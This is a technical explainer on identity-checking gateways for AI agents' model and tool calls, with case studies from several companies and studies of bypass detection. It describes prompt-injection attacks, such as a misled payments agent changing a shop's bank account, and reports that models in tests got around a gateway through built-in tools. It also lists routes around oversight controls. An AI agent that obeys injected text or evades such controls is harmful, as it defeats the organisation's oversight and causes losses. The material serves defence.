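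A stricter reading would treat each reply from the model as a separate call. The gateway would then have to inspect the messages inside the connection to find where each reply starts, but PayPal designed its voice path to forward them without delaying them. It would be simpler for the gateway to look up the status of each connected agent every ten seconds and close the connection if the agent is no longer active. For 2,000 conversations, that is 200 lookups a second, less than a tenth of the request rate in PayPal's benchmark.

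Deciding when to end a live conversation is harder. PayPal tries never to drop a customer. When it replaces a server, the old one can wait up to an hour for conversations to finish, and the company made more than ten updates during live voice traffic without losing a call. Revoking an agent, however, may require cutting a conversation off. If the agent has only reached its retirement date, the gateway could let the conversation finish and refuse the next one. If the agent is reading out other people's account details, the gateway should disconnect it immediately, preferably with a human ready to take over.

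Long text replies have a milder version of this problem. The gateway finishes its checks before the reply starts, so an agent revoked partway through may still receive the rest. But the agent needs another model call to decide on its next step, and the gateway can refuse that call.

### Why a shared provider key hides the caller

Many organisations start by giving every engineer the same provider key. According to Cloudflare (2026), which sells network and security services, a typical result is that nobody can explain the invoice at the end of the month. The cause might be an intern using an expensive model to sort email, or an automated job that used 50 million tokens over a weekend.

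The provider identifies its customer by the key. If ten agents send the same key, the provider authenticates one customer, adds up their usage and applies one quota. Connors, Howard and Hu (2026) point out in *Control AI spend with per-application token rate limiting* that when one program exhausts the quota, every program that shares the key starts to fail at the same moment. It is then hard to tell which program used up the quota.

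Self-declared names don't reliably identify the agent making a call. Cloudflare's gateway lets applications attach labels such as a team or a user, but the company acknowledges that the gateway doesn't verify them. A developer who copies one agent's settings into another will probably copy the label too.

Even with credential brokering, the provider may see only one key, so the organisation has to identify the caller from the gateway's log. If the provider reports that somebody used the key to write malware at 2:03 p.m., the organisation has to find the matching call among all the calls the gateway forwarded in that minute. PayPal relies less on the log for some providers because it uses a separate credential for each person or application, so the provider can tell them apart in its own records.

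### What other gateways check

Three products that other organisations can use differ from PayPal's gateway, and from each other, in which identity they check on a model call.

Cloudflare added identity checks to its AI Gateway in August 2026, as an open beta. According to Cloudflare's *Identity-aware controls are now available in AI Gateway* (2026), a customer puts the gateway behind Cloudflare Access, the company's sign-in service. An employee signs in with a work account, and Access issues a token that the employee's software sends with each request. The gateway takes the user ID from the verified token and uses it in logs, routing and spending limits. A caller can't forge this ID by adding a label, because the gateway discards any label that begins with a reserved prefix.

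The design suits an employee with a coding assistant better than an agent that works alone. Such an agent would normally present a service token, a credential for software. Cloudflare adds no user ID to these requests because no individual user is behind them, so per-user spending limits do not cover them. In June the company had planned to give each agent a named service token and include that name in every log entry. Access can still refuse an agent that has no valid token, but only at the custom address the customer has protected. The gateway's default address stays outside Access and accepts the gateway's ordinary tokens.

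Cloudflare also uses identity to look for agents that start behaving strangely. *Catching rogue AI behavior with identity-aware analytics*, by Lu, Johnson and Kumar, describes an alert that compares the cost of each session with the same account's sessions over the previous 30 days. The alert doesn't block anything. Its example is an agent that always spends $5 and suddenly spends $50. But the alert also requires the session to be among the most expensive 1% in the whole organisation, which in Cloudflare's own traffic meant at least $200, so the $50 session would not trigger it. This makes the alert better at finding expensive accidents than at finding an agent that has gone wrong but spends little.

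Microsoft made Azure AI Gateway generally available as a separate service in November 2026. According to *Notes of the week* (Baeke, 2026), it covers models from Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google, and uses Entra roles to control access. *A closer look at Microsoft Foundry AI Gateway* (Rios, 2026) describes a deployment in which the client proves its identity to the gateway through Entra, and the gateway then uses its own identity to call the model. The gateway can also cap each caller's estimated spending. Rios found that clients with the right permissions could still bypass the gateway and call the model directly.

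An Entra identity can belong to a person, an application or an agent, so Azure can tell agents apart if each has its own identity. In a Microsoft training exercise for an earlier version of the gateway, one agent makes 50 times its normal number of model calls per task, and a security engineer has to stop it without disturbing the others. The engineer finds the agent's ID in the gateway's log and removes the agent's role. However, a team could give the same role to an ordinary application identity and run an unregistered agent under it, so having the role doesn't prove that an agent is registered.

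The third product, agentgateway, is open source, and companies can run it themselves. It can check a virtual key, a signed token or a workload's certificate. agentgateway's *Virtual keys* uses the example of two users, Alice and Bob, who each have a key. An unknown key gets a 401 error, a request for a forbidden model gets a 403, and a caller who has exceeded a token budget gets a 429. Developers can learn more from these codes than from PayPal's single 404, but callers can also learn which kind of rule blocked them. An administrator can delete Bob's entry and leave Alice's key working. By default, either key works for any model the provider offers, so the administrator has to add the restrictions.

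Connors and colleagues combine agentgateway with Microsoft's Kubernetes service to identify programs by certificate, so application teams don't handle keys. Their example sets a budget of 100 tokens a minute "per application", but the configuration counts tokens by namespace, a named group of programs in Kubernetes. Two agents in the same namespace would share one budget, and either could use all of it. To give each agent its own budget, the administrator has to count tokens by an identifier unique to that agent.

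Cost may decide which check a team adopts. Hurier's *LiteLLM is the known option. agentgateway is the open one* compares agentgateway with LiteLLM, a well-known LLM proxy. LiteLLM's free version includes virtual keys, but checking signed tokens from a company's login system requires a paid licence. The open-source version of agentgateway includes both. Hurier is an ambassador for the foundation that hosts agentgateway, but the difference in licences is easy to verify. Azure charges $500 a month for each gateway after 10,000 free requests. An agent that makes 300 calls per task would use up the free requests in about 33 tasks.

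| Gateway | Identity checked on a model call | How an agent working alone appears |
|---|---|---|
| PayPal | A person or a registered application | As an application, if it has its own registration |
| Cloudflare, behind Access | A signed-in person, or a service token | As a service token, with no user ID |
| Azure AI Gateway | An Entra identity with a suitable role | As itself, if it has its own Entra identity |
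| agentgateway | A virtual key, signed token or certificate | As whatever name its key or certificate carries |

An organisation could apply the full rule with agentgateway by generating the gateway's list of virtual keys from the agent registry, with one key for each active agent. When someone suspends or retires an agent, the organisation's software would remove its key. Once the gateway had loaded the new list, the agent's calls would get a 401 error. Azure could work in a similar way if the same software removed the agent's role.

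Either arrangement depends on its settings staying in force. The agentgateway project warns that separate policies for authentication, model access and rate limits can overwrite one another even when the system reports accepting them all. An administrator who adds a rate limit could therefore switch off the identity check without noticing. After every change, the team should send a call with an unlisted key and check that the gateway refuses it.

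## Checking identity on tool calls

A model call produces text, while a tool call can merge code, move money or delete records. Some of those changes are hard to undo, so the gateway has to check the caller before the tool runs. It has to do this even if it already checks model calls, because the agent program can alter what the model asked for or call a tool the model never mentioned.

### What a tool gateway can read

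Suppose a shop's support agent is handling a complaint and its model generates a request for a $40 refund. A gateway for model calls receives this request only as text in the model's reply. A tool gateway receives the refund call itself, along with the agent's credential. It can check the caller, tool and arguments against its policy, and block the call before any money is refunded.

The gateway can also look up facts that the call doesn't contain. Google's *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to external MCP* explains that Google's gateway reads the tool's name from the body of an MCP request and finds the tool's description in a registry. The description has labels for properties such as "read-only" and "destructive", so an administrator can bar an agent from destructive tools without naming each one. But in Google's tutorial the labels come from the MCP server's own description of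 its tools, so the gateway will treat a deletion tool as read-only if the server's developer has labelled it that way.

A single rule in the agentgateway software can specify both the caller and the tool. In an example from agentgateway's *MCP authorization*, only a user called "test-user" may call the tool `add`, while anyone may call `echo`. The gateway also removes forbidden tools from the list it shows each caller, so the model is less likely to try to call them. The gateway still needs to check each call, because an agent may get a hidden tool's name from another source. A rule open to anyone, like the one for `echo`, would also admit unregistered agents unless a separate policy rejects callers without a credential.

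### How Snap lost the requester

Snap, which makes Snapchat, has a central gateway between its employees' agents and its internal tools. Snap's *MCP Gateway* describes an early test in which an MCP server worked on an engineer's own machine but failed behind the gateway. The destination service refused the call as forbidden, and its logs showed that the caller was the MCP server's service account, an account for software, rather than the engineer. In another test, an agent on a remote machine proposed a code change for an engineer, and GitHub showed the agent's app as the author.

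Both failures had the same cause. Snap's internal services authenticate each other in pairs, so if service A calls B and B calls C, C can identify B but not A. When engineers called from their own machines, the gateway could identify them and pass their names on. A remote agent added another step, and Snap had no trusted way to pass the engineer's name through it, so everyone who used the agent appeared as the same agent.

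If Snap had given the agent's account enough access to do everybody's work, the calls would have succeeded, but anyone who could talk to the agent would have gained all that access.

### A token with two names

Snap gave each agent a service account registered as that agent. A new agent starts with default read-only permissions and needs a grant for anything more. Both the agent's team and the tool's owner must approve a grant for a destructive tool.

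Snap's security and developer-productivity teams then built the Agent Attestation Token. It names the original requester, who may be a person or another agent, and the agent making the call. Suppose an engineer sends a message on Slack to Casper, an agent that Snap's employees use to sort tickets and analyse data. Snap handles the request as follows:

1. Snap's software verifies Slack's signature on the message and looks up who sent it.
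2. Casper gets a token that names the engineer as the requester and Casper as the agent.
3. Casper sends the tool call to the gateway with the token.
4. The gateway reads the token and asks Snap's authorisation service whether to allow the call.
5. If the answer is yes, the gateway records the engineer as the requester and forwards the call and the token to the MCP server, which passes the token to the internal service.

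The service at the end of the chain now gets both names. The design depends on who can get such a token, because a program that could name anyone as the requester could pose as any employee. Snap allows only a few trusted services, including Casper, to name someone else. An attacker who took over Casper could presumably still pose as any employee, though Casper's own permissions would limit the damage. Most of Snap's agents can't act for a person, so they make calls only as themselves.

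When a person calls a restricted tool through an agent, the gateway checks that both the person and the agent may use it, much as HashiCorp's Vault does. If a tool is reserved for one team, an engineer from another team can't reach it through the agent Casper, even if Casper has access, and a member of the right team can't reach it through Casper unless Casper has a grant for it. If the gateway checked only the person, the agent could do everything that person can do, including things nobody had considered letting an agent do.

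By October 2026 the gateway served more than 60 MCP servers with over 1,100 tools. In the week ending October 11, people and Casper made about 1.6 million tool calls through it. Automated programs running under service accounts made several million more, roughly 10 million according to Snap's chart, so people and Casper accounted for about one call in seven. The check on both person and agent probably applies to an even smaller share, because the 1.6 million includes calls that people made without Casper. For most calls, then, control depends on the permissions of the one service account making the call.

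For calls to outside services such as Jira, a separate service run by Snap's security team, rather than the gateway, stores each employee's login and adds it to the call. The outside company therefore sees the call as coming from that employee. Snap's own logs can show that an agent was involved, but the outside company's logs may not.

### Giving the agent its own account or labelling the employee's

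Cloudflare chose not to give its internal agents their own accounts. *WriteGuard*, by Roe-Meschke and Johnson, begins with an imaginary engineer, Joe, who seems to close thousands of tickets in one afternoon. One of his background agents is responsible, but the ticketing system attributes every change to Joe, who has also been closing tickets by hand. Finding the agent takes half an hour, and then somebody has to work out which tickets to reopen.

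At Cloudflare, an agent works with the permissions of the employee using it. The company decided that giving agents separate accounts would create a second set of permissions to manage and make it less clear who was responsible for each agent. It built WriteGuard to add details of the agent's software and session to the employee's identity. When an agent posts a comment, for example, WriteGuard visibly labels it as written by an agent for that employee.

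WriteGuard also assigns each tool to one of four risk tiers. An agent can read a proposed code change freely and can comment on it, but WriteGuard labels and logs the comment. The agent can't merge the change, because merging at Cloudflare usually starts a deployment, and the company wants a human to make that decision.

Labels would have made it quicker to find Joe's runaway agent, but they wouldn't have stopped it from closing tickets if the tool was enabled and Joe was allowed to use it. Under Snap's system, an agent that summarises tickets could have permission to read them but not to close them, even if its user can close them. This takes more administration because somebody has to review each grant. A gateway that requires a registered identity for each agent needs something like Snap's approach, since Cloudflare's lets an agent make tool calls with only an employee's identity and a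 session label.

### Google's Agent Gateway, step by step

Google sells a gateway that handles all of an agent's outgoing traffic. Google's *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to VPC network* is a tutorial with an agent that answers questions about the weather. When someone asks how warm it is in New York, the agent calls a weather tool on an MCP server. Based on Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*, the call goes through these steps:

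1. The agent sends the call, and the gateway intercepts it. The agent proves its identity with a certificate.
2. Google's access service, Identity-Aware Proxy, checks that a policy allows this agent to reach this destination. It also applies any boundary that confines the agent to a fixed set of resources.
3. The gateway looks up the destination in the Agent Registry. If the destination isn't there, the call can proceed only if a policy explicitly allows its address.
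4. The gateway applies any further filters that the organisation has set up. These can scan the call for sensitive data or hidden instructions, apply rules written in plain language, or ask the organisation's own authorisation software.
5. The gateway forwards the call. The weather server then applies its own permissions.

If no policy allows the call, the gateway refuses it with a 403 error.

In step 3 the gateway looks up the weather server, not the weather agent. Google recommends registering destinations so that the gateway can apply rules to individual tools, but doesn't always require it. Google's setup instructions also include registering the agent, but in the sequence for an outbound call, the gateway relies on the agent's identity and the access policies and doesn't check whether the agent has an active registry entry.

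Access policies can also largely enforce registration if administrators write them narrowly. Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview* explains that a policy can name individual agents or a set of them. If a policy covers every agent in a project, a new agent gets access as soon as someone deploys it, even if nobody has reviewed it. To require registration, an organisation would have to name agents individually and remove each one from the policies when retiring its registry entry.

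The gateway controls outbound calls only from agents on two Google platforms, Agent Runtime and Gemini Enterprise. It doesn't cover a coding agent on a developer's laptop or an agent in another company's cloud. Even on Agent Runtime, someone has to connect the agent to the gateway. Google Cloud's *Route Agent Runtime traffic through Agent Gateway* shows how an administrator can block any deployment that doesn't use an approved gateway. It also notes that agents created before April 29, 2026 can't be connected, so an organisation would have to recreate them. If a team deploys an agent without requesting an agent identity, the agent runs under a default service account, and a policy can't target it individually.

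Model calls go through the same gateway as tool calls. In the weather tutorial, the agent's requests to Google's Gemini model and to the weather server both need a policy that allows them. Google Cloud warns that an agent may fail to deploy if nobody has allowed its model calls. The administrator has to register every hostname the agent might use to reach the model platform, because the gateway doesn't accept wildcards.

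The gateway controls model calls less precisely than tool calls. It parses only MCP requests in enough detail to distinguish one tool from another. For a registered model endpoint, the access rules can check little more than the endpoint's name. Google also groups the model platform with three other services, including the one that collects the agent's telemetry, under one registry entry and one policy. An administrator who withdrew that policy to stop the agent's model calls would also lose its telemetry, perhaps during an investigation. It would be better to register the model platform separately.

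The tutorial begins in dry-run mode, where the gateway logs its decisions without blocking anything. This is a sensible way to find out which services an agent needs, but an organisation that stays in this mode has no control over its agents. If the access service fails to respond, the gateway lets calls through under the dry-run settings and refuses them under the enforced settings.

Okta, which sells login systems, has a tool gateway that covers more kinds of agent than Google's does. According to Okta's *The AI security blind spot in your enterprise*, the gateway works with any agent that a team can point at an MCP address, including Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, and links each call to an agent and a person. It handles tool calls but not model calls, and it was still a research release when Okta described it.

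### What happens when the model decides

Many agents rely on the model to refuse requests from people who have no right to make them. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested whether 15 models would refuse such requests, and then put a gateway in front of the tools. The attacks came from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead agents that had email, files and a command line. In one typical case, the agent obeys an order from someone who isn't its owner.

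Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, checks the person behind each request. Every user has a secret key and signs each message to the agent. The signature covers the user's name, the session, a hash of the message, the time and a number that can be used only once. The gateway accepts a message only if it is less than five minutes old and hasn't arrived before. It then treats the sender as the session's active user, and every tool call must cite the latest message from that user. If the agent reads an email containing the words "the owner has approved this", the claim has no effect because the owner hasn't signed it.

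Before allowing the call, the gateway then checks that the user's role permits the tool, that the arguments are acceptable, and that the agent hasn't made too many calls. For example, a policy might let a user fetch web pages only from listed addresses. The gateway runs on a machine the agent has no credentials for, so a misled agent can't rewrite the policy. The agent's software has its own token, which never counts as proof of the user's identity. An organisation could link that token to an entry in its agent registry.

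In the main experiment, Kodathala ran eight attack scenarios five times on each model, and counted an attack as successful if the model attempted the dangerous call even once. Among the models that faced all eight scenarios, the refusal rate ranged from 38% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 100% for Fable 5. Opus 4.8, the most expensive model in the test, refused half. Qwen3 Max refused one of the four scenarios it faced, and the provider's rate limits prevented the other four from running. With only eight scenarios, each one moves a model's score by 12.5 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

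No attack succeeded on calls that went through the gateway, whichever model made them. The policy reserved the dangerous tools for the owner, and the gateway had identified the attacker as someone else, so it was bound to refuse. As Kodathala points out, the useful result is that the outcome no longer depends on the model. A filter that looks for harmful text flagged only four of the eight attacks, since most of them read like ordinary requests and were attacks only because of who sent them.

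Another comparison shows more clearly what identity contributes. Kodathala tested nine cases from *Agents of Chaos* against the full gateway and against versions with parts removed. The full gateway blocked all nine. A version that checked arguments but didn't verify the user blocked four. The other five involved tools the owner needs, such as a command line, and a gateway that doesn't know who is asking can only allow them for everyone or for no one. A version that used delegation tokens but had no rules about arguments blocked none, although such tokens are meant to work alongside a policy. The reduced versions were simplified copies of other people's designs, so the results don't show how the original products would perform.

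The gateway took at most 0.03 milliseconds to decide. That figure covers only the decision, and running the gateway on a separate machine would add network delay.

The results were more mixed on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents do routine tasks while exposed to hidden text meant to hijack them. Kodathala tested Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash on its banking tasks. No attack succeeded against either model, even without a defence. Two of 20 attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash with spotlighting, a common defence that marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. None succeeded with aiAuthZ, and the gateway blocked seven calls that would have helped the attacker, including payments and two password changes.

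The gateway also blocked a legitimate payment, because its policy allowed transfers only to known payees and one task required paying someone for the first time. With both models, the agents completed 80% of ordinary tasks, down from 100%. Fable 5 had resisted every attack without the gateway, so adding it made the agent less useful with no measured gain in safety. The payee list did the blocking, not the identity check, because the instructions in the hidden text went through an agent whose user really was the account holder.

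All of this comes from one researcher, Kodathala, who designed the system and chose the attack scenarios and policies used to test it. Kodathala has released the code and transcripts, so others can repeat the work. The gateway protects only the calls that reach it. In Kodathala's tests with two agent programs, the model could bypass the gateway when the built-in tools were left on.

### The confused deputy

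The banking tasks show that identity alone can't solve the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into misusing its legitimate authority. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) studies how this happens to AI agents.

Suppose a shop has a registered payments agent, and one of the agent's tools changes the bank account that receives the shop's income. The finance manager asks the agent to deal with the morning's messages. One message, sent by an attacker posing as the bank, says that the account number has changed. The agent treats the message as genuine and calls the tool with the attacker's account number.

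The call passes every identity check, and nobody has stolen or forged anything. The agent's certificate is valid, its registry entry is active, and it has permission to use the tool. The finance manager is also allowed to change the account, so the call would also pass a check on both person and agent, like Snap's.

Mellafe Zuvic ran a call like this through LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, using a fixed model output and a simulated shop, and LangChain changed the account. ScopeGate, a checker that compares the account number with a list of approved accounts, refused the identical call. An audit of the public code of LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit found that all three let developers choose which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks whether the values in a call are authorised. Developers can add this check themselves, for example in a gateway.

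Google's access policies have a similar gap. They can check the agent's identity, the tool's name and labels such as "destructive", but Google Cloud lists no attribute for the values of a tool's arguments. A policy can let the support agent issue refunds, but it can't limit them to $100. An organisation would need one of the additional filters, such as its own authorisation software, to enforce that limit.

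The table shows which check would stop each of several bad calls to the shop's refund tool.

| Bad call | Check that stops it |
|---|---|
| An unregistered program calls the tool | The agent's credential and registry status |
| A registered agent calls the tool without a grant | The agent's permissions |
| An employee with no right to issue refunds asks an agent that has it | The person's permissions |
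| A misled agent sends a refund to the attacker's account | A list of approved accounts |
| A misled agent refunds $5,000 for a $40 order | A limit on the amount |
| A misled agent refunds $40 to a real customer who isn't owed it | None of these |

The employee with no right to issue refunds is also exploiting a confused deputy, but an identity check is enough to stop this, provided that the gateway knows who made the request. Snap's token handles this case well. An identity check can't stop the call when the misled agent is working for someone who is authorized to make it, but it still limits which tools the attacker can reach through that agent and helps investigators identify which agent to stop.

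Checks on values have to come from outside the agent. If the payments agent could add accounts to the approved list, a message that got it to change the account could also get it to approve the new one. The checks also need careful testing. An early version of ScopeGate compared each amount with a ceiling but let through "not a number", a value that computers use for invalid results. The corrected version blocked all 48 of Mellafe Zuvic's prepared attacks, as well as 29 unauthorised calls from a model that could read the reasons for each refusal and try again.

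A strict list will also block legitimate calls, as it did with the first-time payment in Kodathala's test. For payments to new accounts, the gateway should instead hold the call until a person approves it. That person should confirm the account number with the payee through a separate channel, because the details on the screen may have come from the attacker.

Even good limits on each call can fail to prevent harm that builds up over many calls. An agent that may refund up to $100 per call could give away $50,000 in 500 calls, unless the gateway also limits the daily total.

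## Closing the routes around the gateway and measuring what it misses

As with Codex, changing the address agents send model calls to makes a gateway available but doesn't force anyone to use it. To do that, the organisation has to remove every other way of reaching a model or tool, which takes longer and usually breaks something people rely on.

A developer can route Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through the gateway by putting the gateway's address in the `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` variable, but can remove it just as easily. If the organisation sets the address through its device-management software, the developer can't override it from the command line. The `allowedProviders` setting can also make the gateway the only destination Claude Code may use on a managed machine. These settings apply only to Claude Code, so a developer can avoid them by installing a different agent on the same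 machine or writing a short script that calls a provider directly.

### Five kinds of route and what it costs to close them

| Route around the gateway | Control | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A team holds a provider key | Cancel the key, and have the provider accept the organisation's keys only from the gateway's address | Teams have to change their software, and the gateway needs its own public address |
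| An employee uses a personal account | A company proxy marks outgoing requests so that the provider refuses other accounts | The proxy has to decrypt staff traffic, and each provider needs a separate arrangement |
| Purchased software has AI built in | Switch the feature off, or let it reach company systems only through the tool gateway | Staff lose the feature, or the supplier has to change its integration |
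| A supplier hosts the agent | Use the supplier's network controls, and admit the agent to company systems only through the tool gateway | The organisation depends on controls that it doesn't run |
| The agent program has its own tools | Turn them off, or run the agent on a locked network without credentials | The agent can do less, or somebody has to maintain an isolated environment for it |

Provider keys held by teams are the easiest route around the gateway to find, because the provider bills the organisation for their use, but moving those teams to the gateway is slow. PayPal had hundreds of applications in production when it built its gateway, and Sasidharan and colleagues report that the company ruled out any plan that required all of them to change. It put the new proxy in front of its existing service, kept the same address, and moved functions across one at a time. An organisation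 whose teams call providers directly has no shared address to keep, so each team has to change its own configuration.

Somebody may still keep a copy of an old key or create a new one. OpenAI lets customers list up to 50 addresses or address ranges from which it will accept their API requests, and Anthropic's *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting* describes a similar list for its Enterprise customers. If the list contains only the gateway's address, a key works only from that address. However, the provider checks the public address from which traffic leaves the company's network, so if the gateway shares that address with the office, a key copied to an office laptop will still work. The list also doesn't affect a separate provider account that a team has opened.

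To help companies block personal accounts, Anthropic lets a company's proxy add a header to each request listing the organisations whose accounts the company permits. Anthropic then blocks access from any other organisation, whether through the website, the desktop app or an API key. The proxy has to decrypt each request to add the header, so the company can read what its staff write. The control also covers only traffic on the company's network, so it misses an employee who pastes a customer's complaint into a chatbot on their own phone.

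Calls made with personal accounts can also pass through the gateway. Anthropic warns that if a company distributes the gateway's address but no gateway credential, Claude Code keeps using the developer's saved personal login. These calls carry no registered agent identity, so a gateway that requires one would refuse them, while a simple LLM proxy might forward them.

AI in purchased software is harder to route through a gateway. If a customer-service package summarises complaints, it probably calls its model from the supplier's servers, so the company's network shows only an ordinary connection to the supplier. Unless the supplier lets customers choose the model's address, the company can't put a gateway in that path. It can still control access to its own systems. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* describes a design in which the systems behind the gateway accept calls only through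 channels that the gateway manages. With that design, a supplier's assistant that needs a customer's order history would have to go through the gateway and identify itself, although the gateway still couldn't see its model calls.

The same approach works for agents that a supplier hosts. Some suppliers also offer their own network controls, as Microsoft does for agents that customers build in Copilot Studio. The organisation should check exactly what these controls cover. For example, GitHub's firewall for its hosted Copilot agent applies only to processes the agent starts through its Bash tool. MCP servers and setup steps run outside the firewall, so it can't force the agent's MCP calls through a customer's gateway.

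### Three defences against built-in tools

Many agent programs come with their own shell, file and web tools. In Kodathala's tests, models used these tools to bypass the aiAuthZ gateway. Kodathala ranks three defences against this.

The weakest method is a configuration check, in which a command-line tool reads the settings of common agent programs and reports a failure if it finds the gateway alongside built-in tools that do the same jobs. Kodathala advises running it automatically whenever the software changes, because one edit could turn the built-in tools back on. The check works only for programs whose settings it can read, and it doesn't stop an agent that is already running.

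Locking the network is a stronger control. The agent runs on an internal network whose only way out is the gateway, and has no access to the host machine's files. The built-in shell may still work, but it can't affect anything outside the agent's container.

Kodathala considers credential brokering the strongest defence. In aiAuthZ, the agent refers to each secret by a placeholder name, and the gateway substitutes the real secret after authorising the call.

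Brokering is stronger than a locked network because a mistake in the network rules matters less. Suppose a shop's support agent can issue refunds through a payment service. An administrator opens the network so that the agent can download software packages, and by mistake also opens a path to the payment service. If the agent holds the payment key, it can now issue refunds without the gateway, but if only the gateway holds the key, the payment service refuses the agent's direct call because it lacks the key.

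Brokering doesn't protect services that don't ask for a credential. An agent with no secrets could still post customer data to a public website, or query an internal database that trusts any machine on the company network. It could also call a model running on local hardware, which the next section covers. The organisation therefore needs the locked network as well. It also has to cancel every key the agent used to hold, since moving a key to the gateway doesn't disable the copy in an old settings file. Kodathala acknowledges that all three defences are deployment choices, which the gateway can't guarantee on its own.

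GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes GitHub Agentic Workflows, a working system that combines the network and credential defences. It runs coding agents on GitHub's automation platform, where every process on the machine can normally read the secrets stored there. GitHub puts the agent in its own container, on a private network behind a firewall. Model calls go through a proxy that holds the model provider's token, and tool calls go through an MCP gateway that holds the tools' credentials. An agent tricked by a malicious web page into searching its container for those tokens won't find them there.

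This makes the agent less useful. A coding agent needs compilers, scripts and project files, and installing them all inside the container would mean opening the firewall to more addresses. GitHub instead gives the agent a read-only view of the host machine's files, with selected folders replaced by empty ones. Whoever selects those folders has to be thorough, because the agent could read a secret in any folder they missed.

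### Locking the network in Kubernetes

The Kubernetes design by Podala Narasimha blocks all of the agent's outgoing connections by default, then allows three destinations: the service that looks up network names, the agent gateway, and one model address at Amazon. The agent can't directly reach the Kubernetes control system it is supposed to operate. Only the tool servers behind the gateway can reach it, and they hold the credentials for it.

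Because of the third rule, only tool calls have to use the gateway. The organisation would force model calls through it too by having the gateway forward them, which the design treats as optional, and then deleting the rule for Amazon's address.

Deleting that rule would also make the lock easier and cheaper to run. The rule has to refer to the model provider by name because the network addresses behind the name keep changing, and support for name-based rules varies among cloud providers. According to Podala Narasimha, Amazon's built-in network policies don't support them, so customers have to install other software or force traffic through a proxy. Microsoft charges extra for them and warns of possible slowdowns above about 1,000 requests a second from one pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs programs. Google limits each name to 50 addresses. If agents need only the name service and the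 gateway, both inside the cluster, ordinary rules are enough, and only the gateway needs access to the provider.

Two gaps would remain. The example lets agents look up any domain name, so a compromised agent could leak small amounts of data by hiding it in those names. More importantly for unregistered agents, the example applies only to programs labelled as agents in one namespace. An agent started elsewhere in the cluster has whatever network access that part of the cluster allows. To catch it, the organisation would have to block access to model providers for every program except the gateway.

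Podala Narasimha accepts that denying connections by default breaks tools that fetch documentation, but it is unclear how much work these rules would cause.

### Finding calls that never reached the gateway

A gateway logs only the calls that reach it, so its log contains at most indirect evidence of calls that bypass it. For example, if a registered agent makes tool calls through the gateway but no model calls, it must be getting its model's output some other way. An agent that never uses the gateway leaves no evidence in the log. The organisation therefore needs records from outside the gateway or must make its own test calls.

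Network logs record which machines connect to which addresses. If every model call is supposed to go through the gateway, any machine other than the gateway that connects to a model provider is bypassing it. Microsoft sells a web gateway that looks for unapproved AI tools this way. It can also block MCP servers by web address, but only after somebody has found the address.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) explains why network logs miss a lot. A log shows a connection but not the program behind it, so an approved application and an unapproved script on the same machine look alike. The log may also not cover laptops outside the office. An agent can reach its model through a relay, a server with an unfamiliar name that passes calls on to a provider. Because one connection can carry many calls, these logs are better for finding machines that make calls than for counting the calls.

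A device scan can identify the program. Canale and Soulis built a scanner for Windows that looks for programs connected to known AI services and checks whether they also run commands. It also reads settings, such as a model address that points to an unknown relay. They tested it in five runs on one workstation, with 12 artificial agents and nine ordinary programs. With a standard user account, it found every agent in at least three runs and flagged none of the ordinary programs. Two simpler rules, which looked for programs that held a web connection and ran commands, each flagged four of the nine, including a routine software installation with npm. A scan for agents therefore has to check which service a program connects to, because many ordinary developer tools also hold web connections and run commands.

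The scanner is more likely to miss agents that aren't running or connected during a scan. Canale and Soulis ran one agent that called its model every ten seconds and closed the connection after five. They caught it in 15 of 40 scans at random moments. If each scan has that 38% chance, five scans while the agent is working would find it about 90% of the time. Scans should run at random times, because a scanner on a fixed schedule can repeatedly miss an agent that also runs on one. In the main tests, where both ran on fixed schedules, the scanner found this agent in three of five runs from a standard account and in none of five from an administrator account, and timing alone caused the difference.

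Scanning more often won't catch every agent. The scanner missed an agent inside WSL 2, which runs Linux in a virtual machine on Windows, and one that used a relay whose address was written into its code. It also missed an agent that ran for five seconds and finished before the scan. Even a long-running agent can be hard to identify if its provider shares network addresses with unrelated websites. The scanner then relies on Windows's temporary record of recent name lookups, which kept OpenAI's entries for a minute at most, so an hourly scan would usually miss an agent that keeps one connection open for an hour.

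To check whether a route is closed, the organisation can run a small script that tries to call each major provider without the gateway from a developer's laptop, a build server and a production machine. The script doesn't need a working key to test the network, because a reply that the key is invalid shows that the call reached the provider. It does need a valid key to test a provider's address list, preferably one with a tiny budget. The team should also try calling tools directly, and repeat the tests after every network change.

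Podala Narasimha proposes switching off the outer defences one at a time in a test environment, to confirm that the next one would stop a harmful call on its own. For example, a team could let the agent reach the payment service over the network and check that its direct call still fails because the agent has no key.

### Comparing the log with the invoice

Suppose an organisation's model providers bill it for 10 million calls in October, but its gateway logged only 9.4 million forwarded calls. The other 600,000 are missing from the log, so the gateway's coverage by calls looks like 94%.

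Both totals must cover the same kinds of calls. The log may include calls the gateway refused, which never reached a provider, and calls to self-hosted models, which no provider bills. If the organisation forgot to remove 600,000 refused calls, its log would show 10 million and the gap would disappear.

The organisation can check usage before the monthly invoice arrives. OpenAI's usage report counts requests and can group them by API key. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* describes a similar report that counts tokens, so the organisation would compare token counts instead of request counts. Anthropic's figures usually appear within five minutes, which makes a daily check practical.

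Grouping by key helps explain the gap. Suppose 450,000 of the missing calls used a key that belongs to the marketing team, and 150,000 used the gateway's own key. The marketing calls bypassed the gateway, and the organisation can ask that team about them. For the other 150,000, somebody may have copied the gateway's key, which would be serious, or the gateway may have lost some of its records, as PayPal's early version did. Even PayPal's current design can lose a few seconds of records when a machine fails, according to Sasidharan and colleagues. Usage without a key, such as calls from Workbench, Anthropic's web page for trying out prompts, needs a separate line.

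The invoice also omits calls from accounts that employees pay for themselves, calls to models that suppliers pay for as part of their products, and unbilled calls to models on local machines. If staff made another 200,000 calls from personal accounts, the true total would be 10.2 million and the share outside the gateway 7.8%, but the invoice check would still give 6%. A team may also have opened its own provider account with a company card. The finance department can look for these accounts by searching card statements and expense claims for payments to AI companies.

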